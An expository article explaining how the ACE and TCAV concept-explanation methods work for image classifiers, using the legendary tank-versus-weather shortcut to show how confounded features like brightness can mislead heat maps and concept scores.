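# Automatic concept-based explanations (ACE) and the problem of telling darkness from tanks

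## What is the tank problem, and what would an explanation have to show?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples, so no programmer writes down which properties of a picture should count. Concept-based explanation methods try to describe the properties a classifier uses in familiar words, such as "wheel" or "striped". Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani, Wexler, Zou and Kim published in 2019, looks for concepts without needing a list from the user. The tank problem is hard for every such method because two properties always appear together in the pictures, the classifier uses only one of them, and the explanation has to identify which.

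### The army's weather detector

The tank problem gets its name from a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot tanks among trees. Researchers photographed woods with and without tanks, trained a network on some of the pictures, and found that it sorted the rest correctly. But on a new batch of photographs, the network did no better than chance. Someone eventually noticed that the researchers had taken all the original tank pictures in one kind of weather and all the pictures of empty woods in another, so the network had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks.

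The earliest known printed version of the story is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, two Berkeley critics of AI. In their version, the tanks stood in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, and the network had learned to separate woods with shadows from woods without. They introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", connectionism being the neural-network approach to AI. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a book that same year but left out the words "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). The version Fraser (1998) put on the web adds numbers: 100 photographs of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone, with half of each locked in a vault for a later test. It also reverses the weather, with the tanks under cloud and the empty woods in sun. Fraser conceded that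 the story "might be apocryphal".

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin believed that the tank story started with him. In a 2013 email, which Eliezer Yudkowsky posted in the LessWrong thread *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where a speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and objected that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He doesn't mention anyone checking this.

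The essayist Gwern Branwen has collected more than twenty tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a page that dates from 2011, and concludes that the events never happened as people tell them. No telling leads back to a first-hand source, and the tellings disagree on nearly every detail, including the decade, the country, the kind of tank, the number of photographs, and whether the tanks had sun or cloud. Branwen suggests that the talk Fredkin heard was about work by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, who built a small network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal remembered it as a success. The army classified the final reports, which would explain why nobody ever published a rebuttal. If Branwen is right about the source, the network may have been unable to rely on brightness as the legend describes, because a 1962 report by the same group describes a filtering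 step that removes the absolute brightness of the image. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still lists the story as Incident 29, with *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* among its three reports.

Branwen also doubts that a modern network would fail in just this way. Engineers routinely rescale images to a standard brightness, train on randomly brightened and darkened copies, and start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a million other photographs. These steps do make this exact failure less likely. But Branwen also calls such failures neither very serious nor very common, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and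 that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still lists colour casts, which are similar to brightness differences, among the signals that image models often rely on, along with watermarks and background textures.

### Two rules, one set of photographs

So take the legend as a thought experiment and fix its details. In the tank case, every photograph with a tank is bright, every photograph of forest without a tank is dark, and the classifier learns brightness. This is Fredkin's weather and not Fraser's, though nothing hangs on the choice. (The company Aligned AI has since trained a real network on photographs of this sort.)

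A network processes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first list holds the pixel values, and the last holds a score for each category, here "tank" and "no tank". Training adjusts the layers until the scores agree with the labels. The lists between the first and the last are the network's activations. If a layer puts out 500 numbers, each image corresponds to a point in a 500-dimensional space, and explanation methods that look inside a network mostly study how images are arranged in that space.

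In the tank case, the rules "say tank if there is a tank" and "say tank if the picture is bright" both agree perfectly with the labels. They disagree only on photographs of a tank in the gloom or an empty wood in sunshine, and the data contain neither. Brightness and tanks are therefore completely correlated in the labelled photographs. They are confounded features, meaning that they occur together, so the data alone cannot show which one matters. A few photographs of tanks in the gloom would make the correlation incomplete, and a network that used brightness alone would get those wrong.

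Brightness in this case is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but isn't what the label is meant to capture. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguish two origins of such correlations. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a bird classifier that relies on the background exploits a pattern in the world. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the pattern comes from how somebody collected the data. The tank case is of the second kind, since tanks don't make the weather sunny. Steinmann and colleagues also insist that a spurious correlation can be perfect. Whether a correlation is the one the designer wanted depends on the task, not on how strong it is.

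Holding back some photographs for a test, as the army does with its vault, cannot show whether a network has learned to detect tanks or darkness. Geirhos and colleagues show why with a toy example. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when they moved the shapes around, because it had learned location. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all solve the original task, so testing on images from the same source cannot reveal which one the network uses.

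Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which features a network learns when more than one predicts the label, using artificial images whose shape, colour and texture they could control. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be decoded from the trained network's activations almost without error, and shape much less accurately. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than it had been before training. The favoured feature was the one easier to decode from the untrained network. In another experiment, on strings of ones and zeros, the network favoured an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time over a harder one that matched it 90% of the time, so a network can favour a shortcut even when it predicts the label imperfectly. Hermann and Lampinen did not test brightness, but average brightness is about as easy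 to detect as any feature of an image, and easier than a half-hidden tank.

### Why a heat map is not enough

The usual way to investigate an image classifier's decision is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each part of the image by how strongly it influences the score. This can work very well. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whom Branwen quotes, once had student workers photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier was surprisingly good, but a heat map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a deliberate version, in which a network learns that a white square in the corner means "automobile". On images with the square, one common kind of heat map picked out that corner 96% of the time and another, Grad-CAM,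 100%.

Unlike bubbles and corner squares, brightness has no particular location in the image. Suppose the tank score is the average brightness of the n pixels times a positive number w. Raising any one pixel by one unit then raises the score by w/n, whether that pixel belongs to the tank, a tree or the sky, so a heat map of this sensitivity is flat. Some methods multiply the sensitivity by the pixel's own value, which highlights the brightest pixels. These may well include the sunlit hull of the tank. If they do, a reader of the map would wrongly conclude that the classifier had found the tank. Real networks give messier maps than this formula, but they present the same difficulty. The pixels that make up the tank also contribute to the brightness, so highlighting them cannot show which property the classifier uses.

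Branwen thinks a heat map would still show that something was wrong, since a tank detector's map would not light up random-looking pixels everywhere. That seems right for the flat map but wrong for the misleading one. Even when a heat map reveals a problem, it doesn't identify the cause, because a scattered map would fit a classifier that relied on film grain or leaf texture just as well. *Explaining in Style* (2021) argues more generally that heat maps cannot properly explain attributes without a location, such as size or colour, and that they show where a change to the image would matter but not what the change would be. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) makes the same criticism for colour, pattern and texture.

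People can also misread the maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim and colleagues (2017) showed heat maps to 50 people and asked whether the object in the picture or a caption printed on it mattered more to the network. They chose correctly 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, even though the captions had a fixed place in the image. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants with heat maps talked more about legs, tails and bellies, and less about colour and background, than participants without. That focus is unhelpful for finding out whether a network relies on brightness, and the study suggests supplementing the maps with overall measures such as contrast or brightness.

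### Encoded is not the same as used

Concepts seem better suited to the job. A concept here is a property that people can name and recognise across many images, such as "wheel", "striped" or "dark". In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) include scene properties like "sunny" among the concepts that researchers have studied, along with objects and their parts. They also note a narrower usage in image analysis, where a concept is a meaningful region of an image. Darkness does not easily fit this narrower definition, so it matters a good deal which definition a method uses.

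Finding a concept inside the network is not enough either, because a network can encode a concept without using it. A concept is encoded if it can be read off the activations, and used if changing it changes the prediction. To test for encoding, researchers typically train a small extra classifier, called a probe, to recover the concept from the activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a study of language models, describes controlled tests in which probes recovered a property with high accuracy even though the task did not require it. In Hermann and Lampinen's networks, the easy feature also stayed fairly readable when it carried no information about the label. Testing for use requires an intervention. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises work by Elazar and colleagues, who erased a property from a language model's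 activations and measured how its output changed. They found that probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the task depended on the property.

A tank detector that relies on brightness may easily still encode tanks. Its early layers respond to edges and shapes, and some trace of a gun barrel may remain in the activations without affecting the output. A statement that layer four encodes tanks would then be true, but it would mislead readers into thinking the detector uses that information to classify images.

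### Where the correlation gets in

Correlation can enter an explanation at several points. The most obvious is the training data, which determine what rules the network could have learned.

A network's activations can also merge two features that are distinct in the world, or preserve one and weaken the other, as happened to shape in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly by forgetting the intended one. If the tank detector follows that pattern, a method that examines a late layer may find little information about the tank.

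The auditor must also choose audit images, the pictures on which to run the explanation method. If the auditor reuses the army's photographs, anything that responds to brightness also responds to tanks, so the method cannot show which of the two the network detects. Even a sound tank detector, trained on tanks in all weathers, would be indistinguishable from a brightness detector if the only audit images were of tanks in sunshine and forests in gloom. New audit images that included tanks in gloomy weather would remove this obstacle, but they could not restore a distinction that the network itself had lost.

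A successful explanation of the tank detector would have to overcome these difficulties and show that the classifier answers "tank" because the photograph is bright, and that at a given brightness the presence of a tank makes no difference. A report that lists brightness, tracks and foliage as important concepts doesn't establish whether the classifier detects tanks but is also influenced by brightness, or doesn't detect tanks at all. The full explanation would also predict errors on kinds of photographs absent from the training data, such as missing a tank at dusk and reporting one in an empty, sunlit wood.

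Anyone with photo-editing software could check whether the network relies on brightness by darkening a picture of a tank, but the hard part is knowing to try it. Steinmann and colleagues observe that tests which alter the image generally depend on someone with knowledge of the domain to guess which alterations are relevant. An automatic method is useful if it can supply that guess, which would need to be fairly exact. Dreyfus and Dreyfus blamed the shadows, and Fraser blamed the colour of the sky. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in a 2011 account transcribed by Branwen, blamed the total amount of light, after a mishap in developing the film. Shadows, sky and total light all change together on a sunny day, so "sunny" would be a useful answer but would still leave three candidates for what the network had learned.

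## How does ACE find concepts and score them?

ACE proposes candidate concepts, then measures how much each one matters to the classifier. Only the first step was new in 2019. The second uses a score from Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues had presented in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

### The score ACE borrows

Suppose someone wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. They collect a few dozen pictures of striped things, which don't have to be zebras, and a set of random pictures. None of the pictures has to come from the network's training data. They run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer, which gives two clouds of points in activation space.

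Next they train a linear classifier to separate the clouds with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The concept activation vector (CAV) is an arrow of length one at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. If a is the list of activations for a picture, the classifier computes v · a + b, where v is the CAV, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the total is positive, the classifier puts the picture on the striped side.

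The training step can mostly be skipped. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) average the activations of the concept pictures, subtract the average over all the pictures, and scale the result to length one. This gives an arrow that points from the average random picture towards the average concept picture. It matches the trained arrow exactly only under strong assumptions about how the activations of the concept and random pictures are distributed, but in practice the two arrows performed similarly, and the new one was about 46 times faster to compute on average. When Schmalwasser and colleagues used the new arrows in ACE, they reached similar insights.

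A CAV built this way contains roughly everything that differs on average between the two sets of pictures. If the striped pictures happen to show mostly animals, the arrow will point partly towards animals. Kim and colleagues found a mild case of this when they used a CAV built from photographs of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes. The three stripe pictures most similar to "CEO" were all pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties.

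If the linear classifier also works on pictures held back from its training, the layer encodes the concept. Colours were easy to read off at every depth of the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, while objects and people became easier to read off in later layers. To find out whether the network uses the concept, TCAV measures how the class score responds to it. Write h(a) for the zebra score as a function of the activations a at the chosen layer. The gradient of h is a list of slopes, one for each activation, and each slope is the rate at which the zebra score rises as that activation increases. The dot product of the gradient with the CAV is the directional derivative:

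S = ∇h(a) · v

S is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move along the CAV, which makes the layer's representation of the picture slightly more "striped". If S is positive, a small move in that direction raises the zebra score.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the stripe CAV is (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph the gradient might be (3, −1), so S = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. For another it might be (1, −2), so S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive, so if S is positive for 70 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.7. The gradient can differ between images only because the later layers do more than take weighted sums. If they took only weighted sums, every image would have the same gradient, and every CAV would score either 0 or 1.

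The TCAV score counts the images with a positive derivative and ignores how large each derivative is. An image whose zebra score would barely rise counts as much as one whose score would rise sharply. A TCAV score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that a concept supplies 90% of the evidence for a class, or even that it contributes more than a concept with a score of 0.6. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes of the derivatives instead, but they chose the count because it is easy to interpret. The derivative also describes only a very small step along the CAV, whereas removing a zebra's stripes altogether would be a very large one.

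### Ruling out flukes

Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even a random set. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of ResNet50, a widely used image network whose last convolutional layer has 100,352 activations. With a hundred or so pictures in a space that large, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups. So a CAV for "striped" might be just an accident of which pictures were used.

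Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so its TCAV scores should be around 0.5. They use a t-test to check whether the concept's average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, and they discard the concept if it doesn't. In one layer of a network they tested, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test, while "striped" passed. ACE's t-test instead compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained with random images in place of the concept images.

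A score that passes the test can still be unstable. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* points out that two runs with different random pictures can give different results and lead people to different conclusions about the same model. Using more random pictures makes the CAV more stable, but the TCAV scores can remain unstable because they depend only on the sign of S for each image. When the gradient is almost at right angles to the CAV, a tiny change in the CAV's direction can flip that sign, and if this is true for many images, the score can jump.

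### Someone has to think of the concept

TCAV can only test a concept that somebody proposes. Kim and colleagues tested "red" for fire engines and "arms" for dumbbells, and they had a reason to test each one. For dumbbells, earlier researchers had generated pictures of what a network associates with the class, and these showed an arm holding the dumbbell. Kim and colleagues also found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", which confirmed a suspicion that the networks were sensitive to gender.

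This works best in fields with a ready list of concepts. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors grade the disease by known signs, which served as the concepts to test. For mild cases, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that indicates a more serious grade. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to put less weight on that sign.

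No such list exists for tanks in a forest, and an auditor can't use TCAV to test for the weather without thinking to collect pictures of it. ACE is meant to fill this gap. *Automating interpretability* (Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim, 2019), an early version of the ACE paper that calls the method DTCAV, considers users who have no candidate concepts, or far too many to try. It narrows the search to what the pictures of the class contain. This makes automation possible, but it means ACE can only propose concepts it can cut out of the photographs it receives, whereas a TCAV user can bring in pictures of anything.

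### From fifty photographs to a list of concepts

ACE explains one class at a time. In the original experiments, it begins with 50 training images of the class, say zebras, and cuts each image into pieces with SLIC, a standard program that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into compact patches. It does this three times per image, aiming for 15 pieces, then 50, then 80. The coarse cut can capture a head or a stretch of grass, and the fine cut can capture an eye. This produces up to 145 pieces per image and about 7,250 for the class. Some pieces from different cuts cover nearly the same area, so ACE measures their overlap and discards near-duplicates.

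A network such as Inception-V3, which Ghorbani and colleagues used, accepts only rectangular pictures of a fixed size, but the pieces are small and irregular. ACE therefore enlarges each piece to the full input size and fills the empty space around it with a uniform grey of pixel value 117, which corresponds to zero for this network. Enlarging the pieces also makes objects at different distances comparable. In one case, two car windows ended up in the same concept even though one was twice the size of the other.

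The padding has drawn a good deal of criticism. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) credits ACE with concepts that people can understand, but objects that filling in and rescaling the pieces introduces noise. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that the fill-in value can itself bias the concepts. A zebra's leg on a grey background, enlarged to the size of a whole photograph, is unlike anything in the network's training data. When a reviewer raised a similar worry, ACE's designers pointed to earlier work, and to their own experiments, in which stretching pieces out of proportion did little harm. Those results address the rescaling but not the grey fill.

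ACE then runs every padded piece through the network and records the activations at the layer "mixed_8", one of the last few blocks of Inception-V3. This is the first step in which the network affects which concepts ACE finds. The earlier steps cut up pictures only by colour and position, so they would have produced the same pieces for any classifier. ACE now treats two pieces as similar if their activations are close together, even if their pixels look rather different.

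ACE groups the pieces with K-means, a simple clustering procedure. It picks 25 centres in activation space, assigns each piece to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pieces, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two other procedures, but K-means gave the best results. One of the others tended to produce between 30 and 70 clusters, which they then had to merge. In each cluster, ACE keeps the 40 pieces nearest the centre and drops the rest as outliers. K-means puts every piece in exactly one cluster, so a piece that is both furry and striped counts towards only one concept.

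Some clusters collect things that have little to do with the class, such as a human face that turns up in a single zebra photograph. ACE filters these out by counting how many photographs a cluster draws on and how many pieces it holds:

- A cluster stays if its pieces come from more than half of the photographs. The ball in basketball pictures is an example, since there is usually just one, but it appears in every picture.
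- A cluster that draws on between a quarter and a half of the photographs stays if it has more than 40 pieces. Hands in basketball pictures fall under this rule.
- A cluster from fewer photographs stays if it has more than 80 pieces and draws on more than a tenth of the photographs. A crowd of spectators appears in few basketball pictures but fills a lot of space when it does.

(These sizes must refer to the clusters before ACE trims them to 40 pieces, since otherwise no cluster could pass on size.)

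The surviving clusters are the discovered concepts. ACE uses the pieces in each cluster as the example pictures for a CAV, computes a TCAV score on a fresh set of images from the class, and applies the significance test. The output is a ranked list of concepts, each shown as a handful of picture fragments and a score. The list doesn't include names, so someone has to look at the fragments and decide that they show "wheel" or "grass".

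ACE could use a different score in place of TCAV's. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest, for instance, averaging a heat map's values over the pixels of each piece.

### Fragments against whole photographs

A CAV depends as much on its comparison pictures as on its concept pictures. According to the instructions for the method's public code, *ACE*, the user prepares folders of comparison pictures, each holding up to 500 drawn at random from the whole dataset. For these experiments the dataset is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The instructions recommend more than 20 folders, and the sample command uses 40. The comparison pictures are therefore complete photographs, while the concept pictures are enlarged fragments on a grey background.

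Because of this mismatch, the linear classifier can separate the two sets by detecting grey borders or the blur of an enlarged patch, as well as stripes. The CAV will then partly reflect these artifacts, and the TCAV score will partly measure how the zebra score responds to them. All the discovered concepts share this problem to some degree, so their ranking may be less affected than their scores. The significance test does little to catch the problem, because its benchmark CAVs separate one set of random images from another, and neither set has padding. Random fragments on grey would make a fairer comparison set.

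### Do people recognise the concepts?

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes, chosen at random from the 1,000 that Inception-V3 distinguishes. They used an intruder test to check whether the concepts made sense to people. Each of 30 participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that was conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen questions used concepts from ACE, and 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand for an existing dataset. On average, participants got 99% of the ACE questions right and 97% of the hand-labelled ones.

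The scores are so close to perfect that the two-point difference hardly matters. They show that the fragments in a cluster usually look alike to people as well as being close together in activation space. But looking alike is a modest requirement, because people could easily pick the odd one out of six patches if the other five were plain blue, whether or not the network used blue to classify images.

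In a naming test, participants described each set of fragments in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word for a set, and 77% gave one of the two most common. Two participants gave the same answer to 5.8 of the 15 questions on average. These figures are much lower than 99%, but this test was harder, because people could use any word they liked and near-synonyms counted as different answers. The designers give "bike", "wheel" and "motorbike" as examples of words people might use for the same set. The designers take the agreement as strong evidence that each set captures one coherent concept. That seems fair, but a wheel and a bike are different things, and someone auditing a network may need to know which it uses.

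*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) asks for concepts to be both meaningful and coherent. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, found these requirements vague and hard to reconcile. Cars, for example, form a meaningful concept, but two cars can look very different. The reviewer also couldn't tell whether ACE's designers would regard a zebra's pattern as a high-level concept or a mere texture. ACE accepts whatever clusters well, so a texture has as good a chance of being accepted as an object does.

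### Do the concepts affect the prediction?

People can recognise a concept that the network ignores, so Ghorbani and colleagues also tested how changing the images affected the network's predictions. They matched each segment of the test images to the nearest discovered concept, then rebuilt the images piece by piece, starting with the highest-scoring concepts. The top five concepts recovered about 90% of the network's original accuracy. With the five lowest-scoring concepts, accuracy reached only about 20%. When they instead deleted the top five concepts from the full images, the network misclassified more than 60% of the images it had previously classified correctly, while deleting the bottom five made little difference. Taking concepts in random order gave results in between.

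This is better evidence than the human tests because it involves an intervention. The random order is a sensible control, since cutting any hole in a picture might lower a network's accuracy. But if high-scoring concepts tend to cover larger areas, part of the effect comes from the amount of picture removed. Deleting a segment also deletes all its properties at once. Removing a patch of zebra skin, for example, removes its stripes, colours, contrast and outline, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show which of these the network was using.

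Explanation researchers call a method faithful if its account matches what the network computes, and many of them measure this by deleting concepts. According to *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026), deletion tests do not properly measure faithfulness. *FACE* (2025) reports that ACE did substantially worse on tests of inserting and deleting concepts than three methods that split up the activations mathematically instead of cutting up the image. The comparison used a different network, ResNet-34, and 10,000 ImageNet pictures, and FACE itself performed best. The paper suggests that ACE's segments weaken the signal, for example by breaking up objects at awkward boundaries. But if deletion tests are a poor measure of faithfulness, ACE's poor results here are no more decisive than its earlier good ones.

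Ghorbani and colleagues also scattered fragments of a class's top concepts at random over a blank image and had the network classify the result. It chose the right class 39.6% of the time on average, compared with 1% for fragments of the five lowest-scoring concepts. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time (the early version prints 0.001%, which must be a mistake).

The success rate varied widely between classes. It was above 80% for zebras, leopards and drilling platforms, so a jumble of zebra skin was usually classified as a zebra. For police vans, rickshaws and bullet trains it was close to zero, which suggests that the network needs the parts to be in the right arrangement. The 39.6% average is also somewhat inflated, because Ghorbani and colleagues chose the number of concepts to stitch together for each class according to what worked best. Even so, a gap between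 40% and 1% is hard to explain unless the high-scoring fragments contain something that the network uses.

### The basketball jersey

The abstract of the early version highlights the finding that players' jerseys had a higher TCAV score than the ball for the basketball class. In the published version, Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that this is because jerseys appear in most images of the class. They inspected 50 images and found a jersey in 48. A network that had learned to associate jerseys with basketball would do very well on such images.

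There is good evidence, besides the TCAV score, that the network uses the jerseys. Inception-V3 apparently answered "basketball" when shown images stitched together from jersey fragments, with no ball in the picture. The ranking shows only that moving along the jersey direction raised the basketball score in more images than moving along the ball direction did. The ball may still have had the larger effect in the images where it had one. The score also doesn't show whether the network responds to the numbers on the jerseys, the coloured cloth or some combination.

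Jerseys and balls are almost completely confounded in these photographs, since every picture contains a ball and almost every one contains a jersey. ACE can still separate them because they occupy different pixels. SLIC cuts them into different pieces, and ACE puts those pieces in different clusters and scores each cluster separately.

Other classes gave similar results. For the European gallinule, a water bird, the grass in the background had a TCAV score of 0.73 and parts of the bird only 0.46, which is about what a random direction would get. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the classifier may be unreliable for this bird and would benefit from training pictures with more varied backgrounds. For lionfish, the reef behind the fish counted as important. More reassuringly, the lettering on police vans had a high score and the asphalt under them did not.

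All of these explanations are plausible, but the network was an ordinary one and nobody knew the right answer in advance. In the experiments on ACE, the designers never trained a network to rely on a particular shortcut and then checked whether ACE would find it. (TCAV had been tested this way, with captions printed on the training pictures.) The lack of such a test matters because every experiment on ACE starts from the concepts it did find. Participants judged those concepts, and the designers added, deleted and stitched together fragments of them. If the network also relied on some property that ACE had missed, people would have found the discovered concepts just as coherent, and deleting them might have hurt the network's accuracy just as much.

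### Concepts made of pixels

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in ACE. It sometimes lists what looks like one concept several times. For example, it reported wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores, and the researchers don't know whether the network represents them differently or the clustering merely split them. A few clusters made little sense to people, although none of these reached the top five for any of the 100 classes. The fixed settings for cutting up images also suit some classes better than others. In the gallinule images, no segment contained the whole bird, so "bird" was never a candidate concept, which may partly explain why the grass scored so well compared with the bird's parts.

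An early version of the text said that ACE removed the need for people to look for concepts. A NeurIPS reviewer, worried about how users would interpret the output, called this a very bad message because segmentation programs can produce garbage, and nobody can use bad concepts to debug the model. The designers agreed to delete the sentence and present ACE as an aid to human experts.

The most important limit comes from the first step of the method. Ghorbani and colleagues write that ACE can only find concepts "that can be expressed with pixels", and that it may miss more complex or abstract ones. In practice, a concept has to be a group of pixels that SLIC will cut out in one piece and that remains recognisable when ACE enlarges it and puts it on grey. Wheels, fur and lettering qualify. A property of the whole scene, such as the arrangement of its parts or the time of day, has no segment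 of its own. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a TCAV concept can be spread over the whole image, because the user defines it with complete pictures. Someone who already suspected the weather could give TCAV a set of gloomy photographs and a set of random ones, while ACE would have to build the same concept from gloomy segments.

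## What would ACE report about a tank detector that relies on brightness?

Nobody appears to have published a test of ACE on images of bright tanks and dark forests. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe a real tank detector that relies on brightness in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, but they examined it with Aligned AI's own method. We therefore have to use the ACE algorithm to work out what it would report, with some help from experiments on skin tissue, diseased leaves and coloured bars.

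The answer depends partly on the network. If the engineers took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained it on the army's photographs, its late layers would probably still respond to hulls, leaves and sky. It would then encode far more than it uses to detect tanks.

### Clusters of bright things

ACE would start with 50 photographs from the tank class, all of them bright. SLIC would divide each one along changes of colour into parts and textures, such as sky, sunlit leaves, grass and tank hull. It would not separate out the brightness of the whole photograph, because that brightness has no edge within the image.

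The clustering step can't recover brightness either. Suppose we score each piece on how much it looks like a tank and how bright it is, so that a piece of hull is (1, 1) and a piece of sky is (0, 1). K-means uses only the distances between pieces, and these two differ only in the first number. Darkening every piece by the same amount would change neither the distances nor the clusters. A property that all the pieces share therefore has no effect on the clustering, however much the classifier depends on it. Brightness would vary if ACE pooled the tank and forest photographs, but ACE processes one class at a time.

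ACE would produce clusters for bright sky, bright leaves and tank hull, but none for brightness itself. Someone who saw only these image pieces would have little reason to label a cluster "bright leaves" instead of "leaves".

ACE can find some colours. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ghorbani and colleagues show a cluster that they call "blue color". But blue pieces form a cluster because other pieces of the same photographs aren't blue. Methods that cut out larger pieces may be worse at finding colours. HU-MCD, which came after ACE, also divides images into segments. *ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a rival approach, says that HU-MCD typically finds items such as "airplane tail" or "sky" and struggles with textures and colours.

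ACE would give a different result for a network that had learned only brightness. Pieces of a sunny photograph still differ somewhat in lightness, so K-means would group them by lightness alone. One cluster might hold white sky, a chalky road and the glint on a turret, and another might hold tree trunks, tank tracks and shadows. An alert reader could guess from these clusters that the network relies on brightness, but could just as easily dismiss them as failures. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) describes running ACE on networks that had not been trained on ImageNet. ACE often grouped unrelated pieces, and the concepts it found in one set of small photographs showed almost no consistency. The paper attributes this to the networks, whose activations were a poor guide to which pieces look alike. A pure brightness detector would produce similarly jumbled clusters, but they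 would accurately reflect what it had learned.

### How a tank hull can score 1.0

As an example of the scoring step, suppose the layer has just two activations, one for tanks and one for brightness, and the tank score equals the brightness activation. The gradient is then (0, 1) for every photograph, because changing the tank activation doesn't change the score.

ACE builds a CAV for "tank hull" by comparing the hull pieces, which average (1, 1), with a set of comparison pictures. Suppose these are dark and contain no tanks, so that they average (0, 0). Subtracting one average from the other gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one. The directional derivative is

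S = (0 × 0.71) + (1 × 0.71) = 0.71

The hull pieces are bright, so their CAV points partly towards brightness. The classifier ignores tanks, so only the brightness part of the CAV raises the tank score. The tank score increases along the CAV for every tank photograph, which gives "tank hull" a TCAV score of 1.0, the highest possible.

Other comparison pictures would mostly give the same result. The random pictures that the *ACE* code uses would here be a mixture of the army's tanks and forests. The hull pieces are (1, 1) in every row of this table:

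| Comparison pictures | Their average (tank, brightness) | CAV for "tank hull" | S | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark forests | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Half bright tanks, half dark forests | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated pictures of medium brightness | (0, 0.5) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Sunny scenes without tanks | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | unstable |
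| Snow scenes, brighter still | (0, 1.5) | (0.89, −0.45) | −0.45 | 0 |

Because the TCAV score depends only on the signs of the directional derivatives, the hull gets 1.0 whenever its pieces are even slightly brighter than the comparison pictures. The significance test wouldn't catch the mistake. CAVs that separate two random sets of pictures point towards brightness about half the time, so their scores average about 0.5, while the hull scores 1.0 in every run. The hull passes the test because moving along its CAV does raise the tank score, although "tank hull" is the wrong name for that direction.

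Goyal, Feder and colleagues found an error of this kind in a real network, reported in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). They trained the network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Swapping a bar's colour didn't change the prediction, so the network had learned to ignore colour. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0. When both colours were equally common in both classes, TCAV correctly gave colour no importance. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation probably caused the error, and the two-activation example shows how it could have. Their correlation was incomplete, but a CAV can tilt towards a correlated feature well before the correlation is complete.

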